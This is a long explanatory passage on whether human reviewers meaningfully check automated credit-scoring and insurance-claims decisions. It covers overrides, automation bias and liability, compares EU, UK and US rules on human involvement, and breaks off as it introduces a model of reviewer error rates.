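# Human review of automated credit and claims decisions: real judgment or rubber stamp?

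## How automated credit and claims decisions reach a human reviewer

Banks and insurers make huge numbers of small, similar decisions, such as whether to issue a credit card or pay for a scan. Both industries automated much of this work long before the present wave of AI. Credit scoring models, which turn facts about an applicant into a number that ranks the risk of default, were already more than fifty years old when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency wrote to the US national banks it supervises about misuse of these models (OCC, 1997). Health insurers have also long used decision trees to approve treatment. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF, reports that 84% of the health insurers that answered a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance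 regulators, said they use AI or machine learning.

Many automated credit and claims decisions still go through a human reviewer, someone who must approve, or may change, a decision that software has recommended or made. A law, a contract or the company's own policy may require this review. The reviewer's job depends heavily on which cases they receive and what the software has already done with them.

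### A loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a credit card. The bank takes some data from her application, such as her income and how long she has held her job, and buys the rest from a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records of what people owe and how they have repaid it. A scoring model then turns the data into a score.

The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual that Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examiners use when they inspect credit card lending, describes the traditional way to build such a model. (The text dates from March 2007, and some lenders have since moved to more elaborate methods.) A modeler gathers a sample, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applications that the bank turned down. The modeler uses statistical analysis to find the characteristics that best separate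 good accounts from bad ones, then assigns points to each possible value of those characteristics. An applicant's score is the sum of her points. On the classic FICO scale, the best known in the United States, scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk of falling seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. The score only ranks an applicant against other people, so to estimate her probability of default, the bank has to look at how its own borrowers with similar scores have behaved.

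Mistakes in the data carry through to the score. The FDIC chapter gives the example of a lender that does not report a customer's credit limit to the bureau. The model may then use her highest past balance in place of the limit, which can make her look as if she has used nearly all her credit. The formula only adds up points, so it does not correct for this, though someone reading the file might spot it.

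Next the bank compares the score with a cut-off, the point below which it does not lend. Managers choose the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Some banks also set a band of scores around the cut-off and send applicants within it to an underwriter, an employee who judges whether to lend. Suppose the cut-off is 660 and the band runs from 640 to 680. The software approves an applicant who scores 720 and declines one who scores 600, and nobody looks at either file. An applicant who scores 650 goes to an underwriter. Some facts, such as a recent bankruptcy, may trigger a denial whatever the score.

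German banks work in much the same way, judging by the interviews for *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG). Most still use fixed if-then rules rather than adaptive AI. A traffic-light system shows green for approval and red for rejection, and only yellow cases go to a risk analyst. The front-desk staff who meet the customer can see the score but have no authority to change a clear result. There are ways round this, though. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker said their situation was understandable and told the adviser to process the application by hand. Economists use the term "soft information" for this kind of knowledge, which comes out in conversation and is hard to record in a data field.

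American mortgage lenders often use a third party's software. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, runs Desktop Underwriter, a program that returns recommendations such as "Approve" or "Refer with Caution" and flags possible inconsistencies in the file. The lender remains responsible for the accuracy of the information whether or not the program flags anything, according to Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022).

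When a reviewer departs from the software's recommendation, lenders call it an override. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the same manual, distinguishes low-side overrides, which approve applicants below the cut-off, such as the woman with 650, from high-side overrides, which deny applicants above it. High-side overrides usually happen because the reviewer has learned something damaging that the score did not include. If a low-side override is a mistake, the bank loses money when the borrower defaults, but the bank's losses do not show when a high-side override has wrongly denied a creditworthy person a loan.

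The same chapter sorts overrides by motive. Some rest on information the scoring process lacked, some on a special policy for certain types of application, and some on what the FDIC calls intuition, where the decision-maker preferred judgment to the model. A count of overrides therefore combines decisions made for different reasons. A policy override, for example, may involve no judgment, since the reviewer is only applying a second rule on top of the first.

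Bank examiners tend to be suspicious of overrides. The OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the improper uses of scoring that its examiners had found, and the FDIC chapter on scoring equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off at all. Examiners worry that overrides will add to the bank's loan losses, while applicants worry that without them nobody will correct a wrong denial.

If the bank turns the woman down, it must send her a notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets the US rule on these notices, gives the lender 30 days from the completed application. The lender must state the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must come from the stage that she failed. If she was denied because of her score, they must be factors in the score; if an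 underwriter denied her, they must be factors that the underwriter reviewed. If her score fell in the gray band and an underwriter then denied her, they must come from both. The reasons should therefore reflect whether a person took part, but they can be very terse. The lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short, and the notice doesn't show how long anyone spent on her file.

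### A health claim

A medical claim starts when a clinic translates a patient's visit, such as one for a scan, into standard codes for the diagnosis and procedure and sends them to the insurer. Clinics increasingly use software for this work too. KFF describes tools that write up the visit automatically, and notes that providers can use AI to assign codes that bring higher payments.

*How claims adjudication works, from claim submission to appeal* (Pak, 2023), on the website of the company Ensora Health, divides the insurer's handling of a claim into an initial review, an automatic review, a manual review and a decision on payment. Not every claim needs a human reviewer. Software can check whether the patient was insured on the day of treatment and whether the plan covers the service. The insurer returns a claim with a correctable error as "rejected", and the clinic can fix it and send it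 again. A "denied" claim has been through the whole process, and reversing the denial usually takes an appeal.

A denied line on a claim carries a reason code. Code 29, for example, means the claim arrived too late, which a person can check in seconds against the submission date, as *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* points out. That check doesn't need a doctor, but clinical review addresses the harder question of whether the care was medically necessary for this patient. The reviewer is then usually a medical director, a physician employed or contracted by the insurer.

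In the 2024 data for plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, insurers attributed only 5% of in-network claim denials to lack of medical necessity and 25% to administrative reasons, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. The largest category, at 36%, was "Other", so the true share of clinical denials could be higher. The figures also cover only claims, and insurers often decide medical necessity before a claim is filed.

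In prior authorization, the insurer decides before treatment whether to cover it. In concurrent review, it decides while care is under way, for instance whether a patient in a nursing facility still needs to be there. In retrospective review, it decides after treatment whether, and how much, to pay. When medical necessity is at issue, all three are called utilization review. The timing matters to the patient because it changes the effect of a wrong denial. After treatment, a wrong denial produces a bill that someone can still dispute. Before treatment, it may mean that the treatment never happens, and during a stay it can force the patient to choose within days between leaving and paying.

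Insurers use AI at each of these points. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites the NAIC survey, in which 37% of large health insurers reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims, and describes how software and staff divide the work. Most prior authorization requests are approved, so the obvious use of software is to approve the easy ones quickly and leave the complicated ones to medical staff. The staff then see a much larger proportion of likely denials. The software may also have prepared the file, so a doctor can formally make the whole decision while relying on a summary the software wrote. Mello and colleagues worry that when a tool gathers the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer starts with an idea of the "right" answer.

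A patient who disagrees can appeal, first to the insurer and then, with private coverage, to an outside reviewer independent of the plan.

When a car or house is damaged, the insurer has to decide whether the policy covers the event and what the repair should cost. Software can estimate the cost from photographs or a list of damaged parts. An adjuster, who investigates and settles the claim for the insurer, then accepts the estimate, changes it or goes to look at the damage. The result is often a sum of money rather than a yes or no, so an override may change the estimate for a bumper by a few hundred dollars.

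### Where the reviewer sits

Some reviewers decide every case themselves and treat the software's output as advice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank employee who looks at an AI system's credit assessment and then decides whether the customer can borrow. In theory this is the strongest safeguard, because a person sees every case. It is also the most expensive, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

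The German risk analyst decides only referred cases. This reserves the analyst's attention for the files that need it, but it doesn't protect applicants whose scores fall outside the referral band. If a reporting mistake lowers a creditworthy applicant's score to 600, the software declines her and the analyst never learns that she applied.

A reviewer may also sign decisions in batches. PBS's *Health insurance claim denials are on the rise* describes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found a system at the insurer Cigna let medical reviewers sign off on 50 charts in 10 seconds. Each denial then carries a doctor's name, though it is hard to see how the doctor could have read the charts.

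The last possibility is that a person reviews the decision only on appeal. An appeal reviewer has an objection to work from, and perhaps new documents, which other reviewers usually lack. But this review happens only if someone appeals, and KFF found that patients in marketplace plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims.

### What can go wrong with review

The usual complaint is that the human reviewer is a rubber stamp. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes an earlier study by Wagner and colleagues, who thought that people often end up in this role because they lack "time, context or skills". A reviewer is a rubber stamp if they sign without examining the case well enough to notice an error, regardless of how often they agree with the software. Someone who reads every file carefully and finds the software right each time is not a rubber stamp, although the two can look identical from outside.

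A reviewer can examine a case and still give the software too much weight. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite is algorithm aversion, which means discounting automated advice even when following it would give better results. Both can occur in the same office. HIIG found that some bank employees were unsure whether their system used fixed rules or AI, and saw a risk that such staff would either accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

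Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, describe a liability sink as a person who bears the blame for a system's errors without the time, information or power to prevent them. The term is modelled on the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In many Tesla collisions, for example, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to do anything, yet in a country like the United Kingdom the driver would probably be liable. The paper is about doctors who use AI to treat patients, and whether the idea fits a medical director or a loan officer depends on who actually bears the consequences when a decision goes wrong. Reviewers may also use the software to avoid blame. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow the computer's advice to reduce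 their own responsibility, in which case the reviewer is using the software as cover and the company is using the reviewer in the same way.

One question about any arrangement for human review is whether reviewers change outcomes at all. The natural measure is the override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation. Published rates can use a different denominator. The FDIC, for example, divides overrides by all applicants, including those no person reviewed, which makes the rate look smaller.

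No override rate can measure whether the reviewers' changes are improvements. That depends on whether the borrower repaid or the patient needed the treatment, and often nobody finds out. If a bank overrides a good score and refuses the loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

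## What the law counts as a human decision

Legislators rarely make firms show that reviewers improve decisions, because this is so hard to find out. A human-oversight mandate (a legal rule that requires a person to supervise, review or make a decision involving software) usually sets requirements for the reviewer instead. The least demanding mandates require only that a person takes part. Stricter ones require that person to know the subject, have the power to change the result, or look at certain information. Hardly any legislature has set a minimum time for each case or asked whether the review ever changes anything.

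If the underwriter for the earlier applicant with a score of 650 is well trained, has full authority to lend and has her whole file on his screen, he already meets most of the tests below before reading any of the file.

### Europe's rule against purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that this right works as a general ban. A firm can still automate the whole decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person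 give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Human review before the decision therefore takes the case out of the ban, while review afterwards happens only if the person asks for it.

The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a bank cannot escape it just by having a clerk press a button. Guidelines issued by European data protection regulators in 2017 treat token human involvement as no involvement. Under these guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider information besides the software's output. An employee who routinely applies automated profiles without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement.

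The guidelines cover authority, competence and information, but the GDPR sets no standard for how well the reviewer does the job. Levitina also points to an awkward incentive. A firm that believes it has a human in the process may conclude it doesn't have to tell applicants about the automation, and applicants who don't know about the software can hardly complain that the human review was only a token.

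In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union looked at the effect of a score instead. In case C-634/21, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

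The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because the bank had made the decision, and the bank could give her none because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as covering cases where the responsible person has real power to decide, as long as the automated result was decisive. On that reading, a person's authority to decide is not enough to make the decision human. But the Court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on a score, and it didn't explain how to tell an underwriter who defers to the score from one who checks each file and usually agrees.

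The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves any automated processing of personal data, so the argument over "solely" doesn't arise. The borrower can ask for an explanation, put her own view and request a review of the decision. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. It excludes mortgages and adds little about what a good review looks like.

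### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the software as well as the decision. It divides duties between the provider that develops a system and the deployer, such as a bank, that uses it. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

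Article 26(2) then requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles give reviewers the means to override decisions, but they don't require anyone to check whether reviewers do so when they should. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises the Act for lacking rules on how an organisation should arrange oversight and how long it should last. A deployer could appoint a competent person but assign her more files than she can review properly.

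The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act covers only part of lending and insurance. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. It also includes systems for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance. The law firm William Fry notes in *high risk ai in financial services* that a credit-scoring system counts as high-risk whatever other functions it has.

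The annex doesn't mention claims, or car and home insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, so the annex appears to exclude software that helps a private health insurer refuse a claim. It does cover software that a public authority uses to decide eligibility for essential healthcare benefits. On this wording, the AI Act would require human oversight of a system that prices private health policies but not of one that recommends refusing claims under them. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to the refusal.

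The draft guidelines also leave out systems that score only companies, even when a lender checks the owner backing the loan. Under the guidelines, a provider can't make a high-risk system low-risk by adding a human reviewer, because the European Commission treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, which credit scoring normally does.

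Some traditional scoring may fall outside the AI Act because it does not meet the Act's definition of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think this is probably true of SCHUFA's system. It could also be true of the fixed if-then rules that HIIG found in most of the German banks it studied, since the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then stays outside the duties until its design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an old scoring model for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The regulation also softened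 the Act's rule on staff knowledge, so firms must now support their employees' "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which are supposed to turn phrases such as "effectively overseen" into requirements an engineer can check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The standards bodies are still working on the rest.

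### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Heavy reliance on a score therefore makes a loan decision more likely to count as solely automated, though it doesn't settle the matter. The government can also make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not.

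Parliament relaxed the ban at the same time. A lender may now generally fully automate a significant decision if it tells the applicant, lets her respond and contest the decision, and gives her access to a human on request. The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including health data, so a health insurer has less freedom than a credit card company.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has gone further than most authorities in describing what reviewers should do. In its guidance on AI and data protection, it expects them to weigh and interpret the recommendation and to consider all the available input data as well as additional factors. It also advises organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the software's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases, the regulator may treat their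 decisions as solely automated. Routine agreement alone is not enough, which is fair because a careful reviewer of a good system will often agree with it, but a firm that keeps no record of the reviewer's reasoning will struggle to show that the assessment was genuine.

### American health insurance

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its strongest rules on human review are in health insurance, where many states have long allowed only clinicians to make certain denials.

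Under section 1367.01 of California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. A health plan's denial letter to the patient's doctor must give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, added a rule that an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must make that determination by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

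SB 1120 also bars a plan from using a tool that bases its determination solely on a group dataset, such as a program that predicts a patient's recovery time only from the records of similar patients. State regulators can inspect the tool, and the plan must periodically review the tool's performance.

This test is more concrete than the European ones because it names the material the reviewer has to consider. However, it sets no minimum review time, and the section's deadlines for answering requests push the reviewer to go faster. A medical director who signs after one second has presumably broken the law, since nobody can consider a clinical history that quickly, but a regulator would have to infer this from the time stamp. That inference would be much harder to make if the director had signed after two minutes.

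Federal rules set a similar test for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare coverage to many older Americans. Before such a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. The plan must base its decision on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, applied these requirements to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility, but it can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. Someone has to reassess the patient's condition. CMS later proposed a separate rule on AI but left it out of the final version in April 2025.

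Several states have since passed laws of their own, and small differences in wording matter a good deal:

- Nebraska forbids a reviewer to use AI as the "sole basis" for denying care as medically unnecessary. An insurer could meet this with fairly thin human involvement.
- Texas forbids the use of an automated decision system to make such a denial "wholly or partly", although software may still do administrative work. Read strictly, this could catch a tool whose recommendation the doctor merely adopts.
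- Maryland, like California, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care and from replacing the clinician's role.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

Arizona's law comes closest to prohibiting rubber-stamp review itself. It applies equally when the recommendation comes from a nurse or an outside contractor, which seems sensible because a doctor can defer to a colleague's summary as easily as to a program's. But "independent judgment" is a mental process, and a doctor's signature on a denial doesn't show whether it took place.

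Federal law limits the reach of these state rules. States generally can't regulate health benefits when an employer pays its workers' claims itself, as is the case for most Americans with insurance through work. They also can't regulate coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 may therefore not protect a patient in California, depending on who funds her plan.

### American credit and the newer AI laws

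US credit law instead entitles a refused applicant to the lender's main reasons, but no general federal rule requires a human to make or review the decision. The bank can tell the woman with a score of 600 that her credit card balances were too high without any employee having seen her application. Fair-lending law, which forbids discrimination, gives lenders a reason to take a second look at denials but does not require them to.

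Giving applicants reasons protects them in a different way from giving them a human reviewer. An accurate list of reasons lets an applicant spot an error, such as someone else's debt listed as hers. It helps less when every fact is right but misleading. Parental leave made one German couple look unable to afford a mortgage, and they needed a reviewer with the power to take an explanation into account.

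California's privacy regulator has written perhaps the clearest definition of human involvement. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which firms must follow from January 2027, apply where software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. Human review takes a decision outside the regulations only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. But the underlying privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial and medical privacy laws already cover, so an ordinary bank loan will often fall outside the regulations. The final version also dropped insurance from its list of significant decisions.

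Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave people the right to appeal harmful automated decisions in lending, insurance and healthcare, with human review where "technically feasible". It did not define an adequate review. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 to allow time for a rewrite, so the 2024 text is better read as a model for a right of appeal than as settled law.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's law and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal statute to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, when KFF published its brief on claims review.

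### Proving that a reviewer deferred to the machine

Laux and Ruschemeier explain how hard it would be for an applicant to prove that her underwriter had simply trusted the score, even if the AI Act's duties were already in force.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Because awareness is a state of mind, a provider might decide that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because the article also requires oversight to be effective, so they would treat the occurrence of the bias as evidence that the duty had not been met. But the deployer controls much of what causes the bias, such as workload and training, while Article 14 places the duty on the provider. They argue that deployers should share the duty through Article 26, though that article doesn't mention automation bias.

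Someone then has to show that the bias occurred. A legal case is usually about one decision or a few, which is rarely enough to prove a tendency. Psychologists detect automation bias through experiments with many decisions, and restaging a bank's review process for a lawsuit would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the practical route is for experts to study the conditions of review. The experts could check what the bank told its reviewers about the bias, or look through time stamps for signs of inattention. Review times were also at issue in the US case over Cigna's batch sign-offs.

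Calling a decision biased also assumes that someone knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from hiring. A provider states that its system is fair if it selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The system then selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%, and the overseer approves the result. By the provider's measure, she missed an error. But EU discrimination law depends more on context than on fixed ratios, so she may have been right, and her approval alone doesn't show that she deferred to the system.

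This argument applies most strongly to an individual complainant. A regulator can answer the objection about single cases by demanding thousands of decisions by the same reviewer. Lending also allows a better check on accuracy than hiring does, because the bank eventually learns which accepted borrowers repaid. But the woman with a score of 650 can't tell from a pattern across thousands of files whether anyone read hers.

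Few of these laws specify what evidence a firm must produce, so the evidence in the last column of the table is inferred from the test each law sets.

| Law | What it requires of the reviewer | What would count as proof of real review |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and information beyond the score | Records of the reviewer's powers and sources; after SCHUFA, also signs that the score was not decisive |
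| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Competence, training, authority, awareness of automation bias and the ability to override | Design documents, training records and logs, with no particular number of overrides |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement | Evidence that reviewers assessed the cases, including how often and why they rejected the output |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed, competent clinician who considers the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | A named clinician, and a file showing that he or she considered this material |
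| Medicare Advantage rules | A professional with relevant expertise, and a decision based on the individual patient | Clinical notes that support the denial without relying on a prediction alone |
| Nebraska | AI is not the sole basis for the denial | Any genuine additional basis |
| Texas | Software makes no part of the denial | Evidence that the tool did only administrative work |
| Arizona | Individual review and independent medical judgment | A separate record for each case, with the medical director's own reasons |
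| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of all relevant information, and authority to change the decision | Training records, written analysis and evidence of real authority |
| Colorado's 2024 text | Human review on appeal, where technically feasible | A working appeal route that reaches a person |
| US credit law | No reviewer required | None; the lender must give accurate reasons |

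## Why reviewers defer, and what an override rate can show

An underwriter can have the authority, training and information the law requires and still accept whatever the software recommends. Often this is sensible. If the software is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who agrees without looking is right just as often, and few people could beat that by reading the files. But the review then gives no protection to the two applicants the software gets wrong.

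In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem, which is that firms automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

### Causes of deference

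Many reviewers are short of time. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Reviewers also become less vigilant when errors are rare, according to the report.

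A reviewer also needs some cue that a decision is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person searches for such cues. There may be none if the underwriter's screen shows only the data that went into the score. For example, if a lender has failed to report an applicant's credit limit, the underwriter works from the same misleading data as the software unless he can open the full credit report or call the applicant.

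A reviewer can't question the model as he could question a junior colleague who recommended a denial. She could tell him which fact worried her and whether a letter from the employer would change her mind. Software can supply explanations, but these don't always help. In a 2021 experiment that the European Union report describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for hypothetical patients. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

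Even a reviewer with plenty of time and a complete file may defer to the software because he would be blamed more for a mistake made against its advice. If he approves an applicant against that advice and she defaults, he has to explain himself, whereas if he follows bad advice, he can say that he did what the system recommended. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as an extra loss that the reviewer feels when he goes against the recommendation and is wrong.

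Suppose a bank loses $500 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and $5,000 when it lends to someone who defaults. (These figures are invented.) An underwriter thinks an applicant has a 7% chance of defaulting. Lending to her has an expected loss of 7% of $5,000, or $350, while refusing her has an expected loss of 93% of $500, or $465, so the bank should lend. The same is true whenever the chance of default is below 500 / (500 + 5,000), or about 9%.

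Suppose the software recommended a denial, and a default after an override feels twice as bad to the underwriter, as if it cost $10,000. His expected loss from lending rises to $700, so he refuses the loan. His personal threshold drops to 500 / (500 + 10,000), or just under 5%. Because the 7% estimate already takes the recommendation into account, he is discarding his own information, including any soft information from talking to the applicant, rather than deferring to better information.

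The model also allows for a penalty on refusing someone whom the software would approve. In lending this penalty is probably small, because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Unequal blame therefore pushes the underwriter mostly towards refusal. As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software should sometimes give no recommendation in borderline cases. The reviewer then loses some information but can use his own without fear of contradicting the software.

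There is some evidence that people do assign blame this way. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and then harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American experiments as finding that lay jurors are more likely to hold liable physicians who reject AI advice. These scenarios involved doctors, though, and a loan officer answers mainly to a manager, who may not react as a juror would.

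### Blame without control

The reviewer may also take the blame for failures he could hardly have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues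 that this account left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had put off dealing with a clogged pipe for weeks.

A crumple zone is similar to a liability sink, but *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes the two. A person can become a liability sink without anyone intending it or benefiting from it. In a crumple zone, the blame that falls on the operator also protects someone else, such as the company that designed or bought the system.

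Lawton and colleagues explain why the law in England tends to produce this result in medicine. A patient who sues the software company has to identify and prove a defect in the product, which is difficult and expensive. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer can usually pay. But the employer is liable only if the doctor is found to be at fault.

Credit and insurance fit the theory less well. A wrongly refused loan rarely makes the news, and the applicant is more likely to complain to the bank than to sue the underwriter. The company can blame the reviewer, the reviewer can blame the software, and the supplier can point out that its customer was responsible for the final decision. Nobody then takes the blame, which is arguably worse for the applicant than the wrong person taking it.

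### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Green examined 41 laws, legislative proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms in ways that they mostly cannot. In the studies Green reviews, people often discount accurate recommendations and follow inaccurate ones, and training and explanations do not reliably prevent this.

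If that is right, the rules can themselves do harm by making a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt. They also let its owners praise the algorithm when it works and blame the staff when it doesn't. Green's starkest example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bore more responsibility than the detective.

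Green also objects to using frequent overrides as reassurance. An agency that would not trust an algorithm without them should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency should have to publish evidence that its proposed oversight works and get public approval.

Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed. One of the more encouraging studies, which Green also cites, is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). It examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software glitch had given some calls the wrong risk score. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave them uninvestigated. Staff investigated 66%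 of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. The researchers think it probably helped that staff could still look up the underlying records and had learned the job before the tool arrived.

Crootof and colleagues argue that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can give reasons for a decision, which helps the applicant decide whether to accept it or how to challenge it. A person with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly be held responsible for it. People are also slow, which can be useful. If a doctor has to read every file before a denial, an insurer can't issue thousands of denials in an afternoon.

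None of these benefits depends on frequent overrides. For example, California requires a denial letter to name the responsible professional, so the patient's doctor can call someone who knows the case, and a regulator can ask that person how they reached the decision.

The argument works only if the named person actually decided. Crootof and colleagues warn that an explanation from someone who doesn't understand the algorithm's basis is "little more than a post hoc rationalization", and they suspect that many humans in the loop are there just to show that somebody has done something. A company could also provide accountability in other ways, such as making an executive answerable for the whole system and running a good appeals office. So the argument gives a decent reason to have a named decision-maker, but it doesn't support the claim that review makes decisions more accurate.

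### When review reduces errors

If each case has a right answer and only two possible decisions, an override either fixes an error or creates one. Whether review makes decisions more accurate then depends on three numbers: the software's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that the reviewer overrides (*s*), and the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overrides (*f*).

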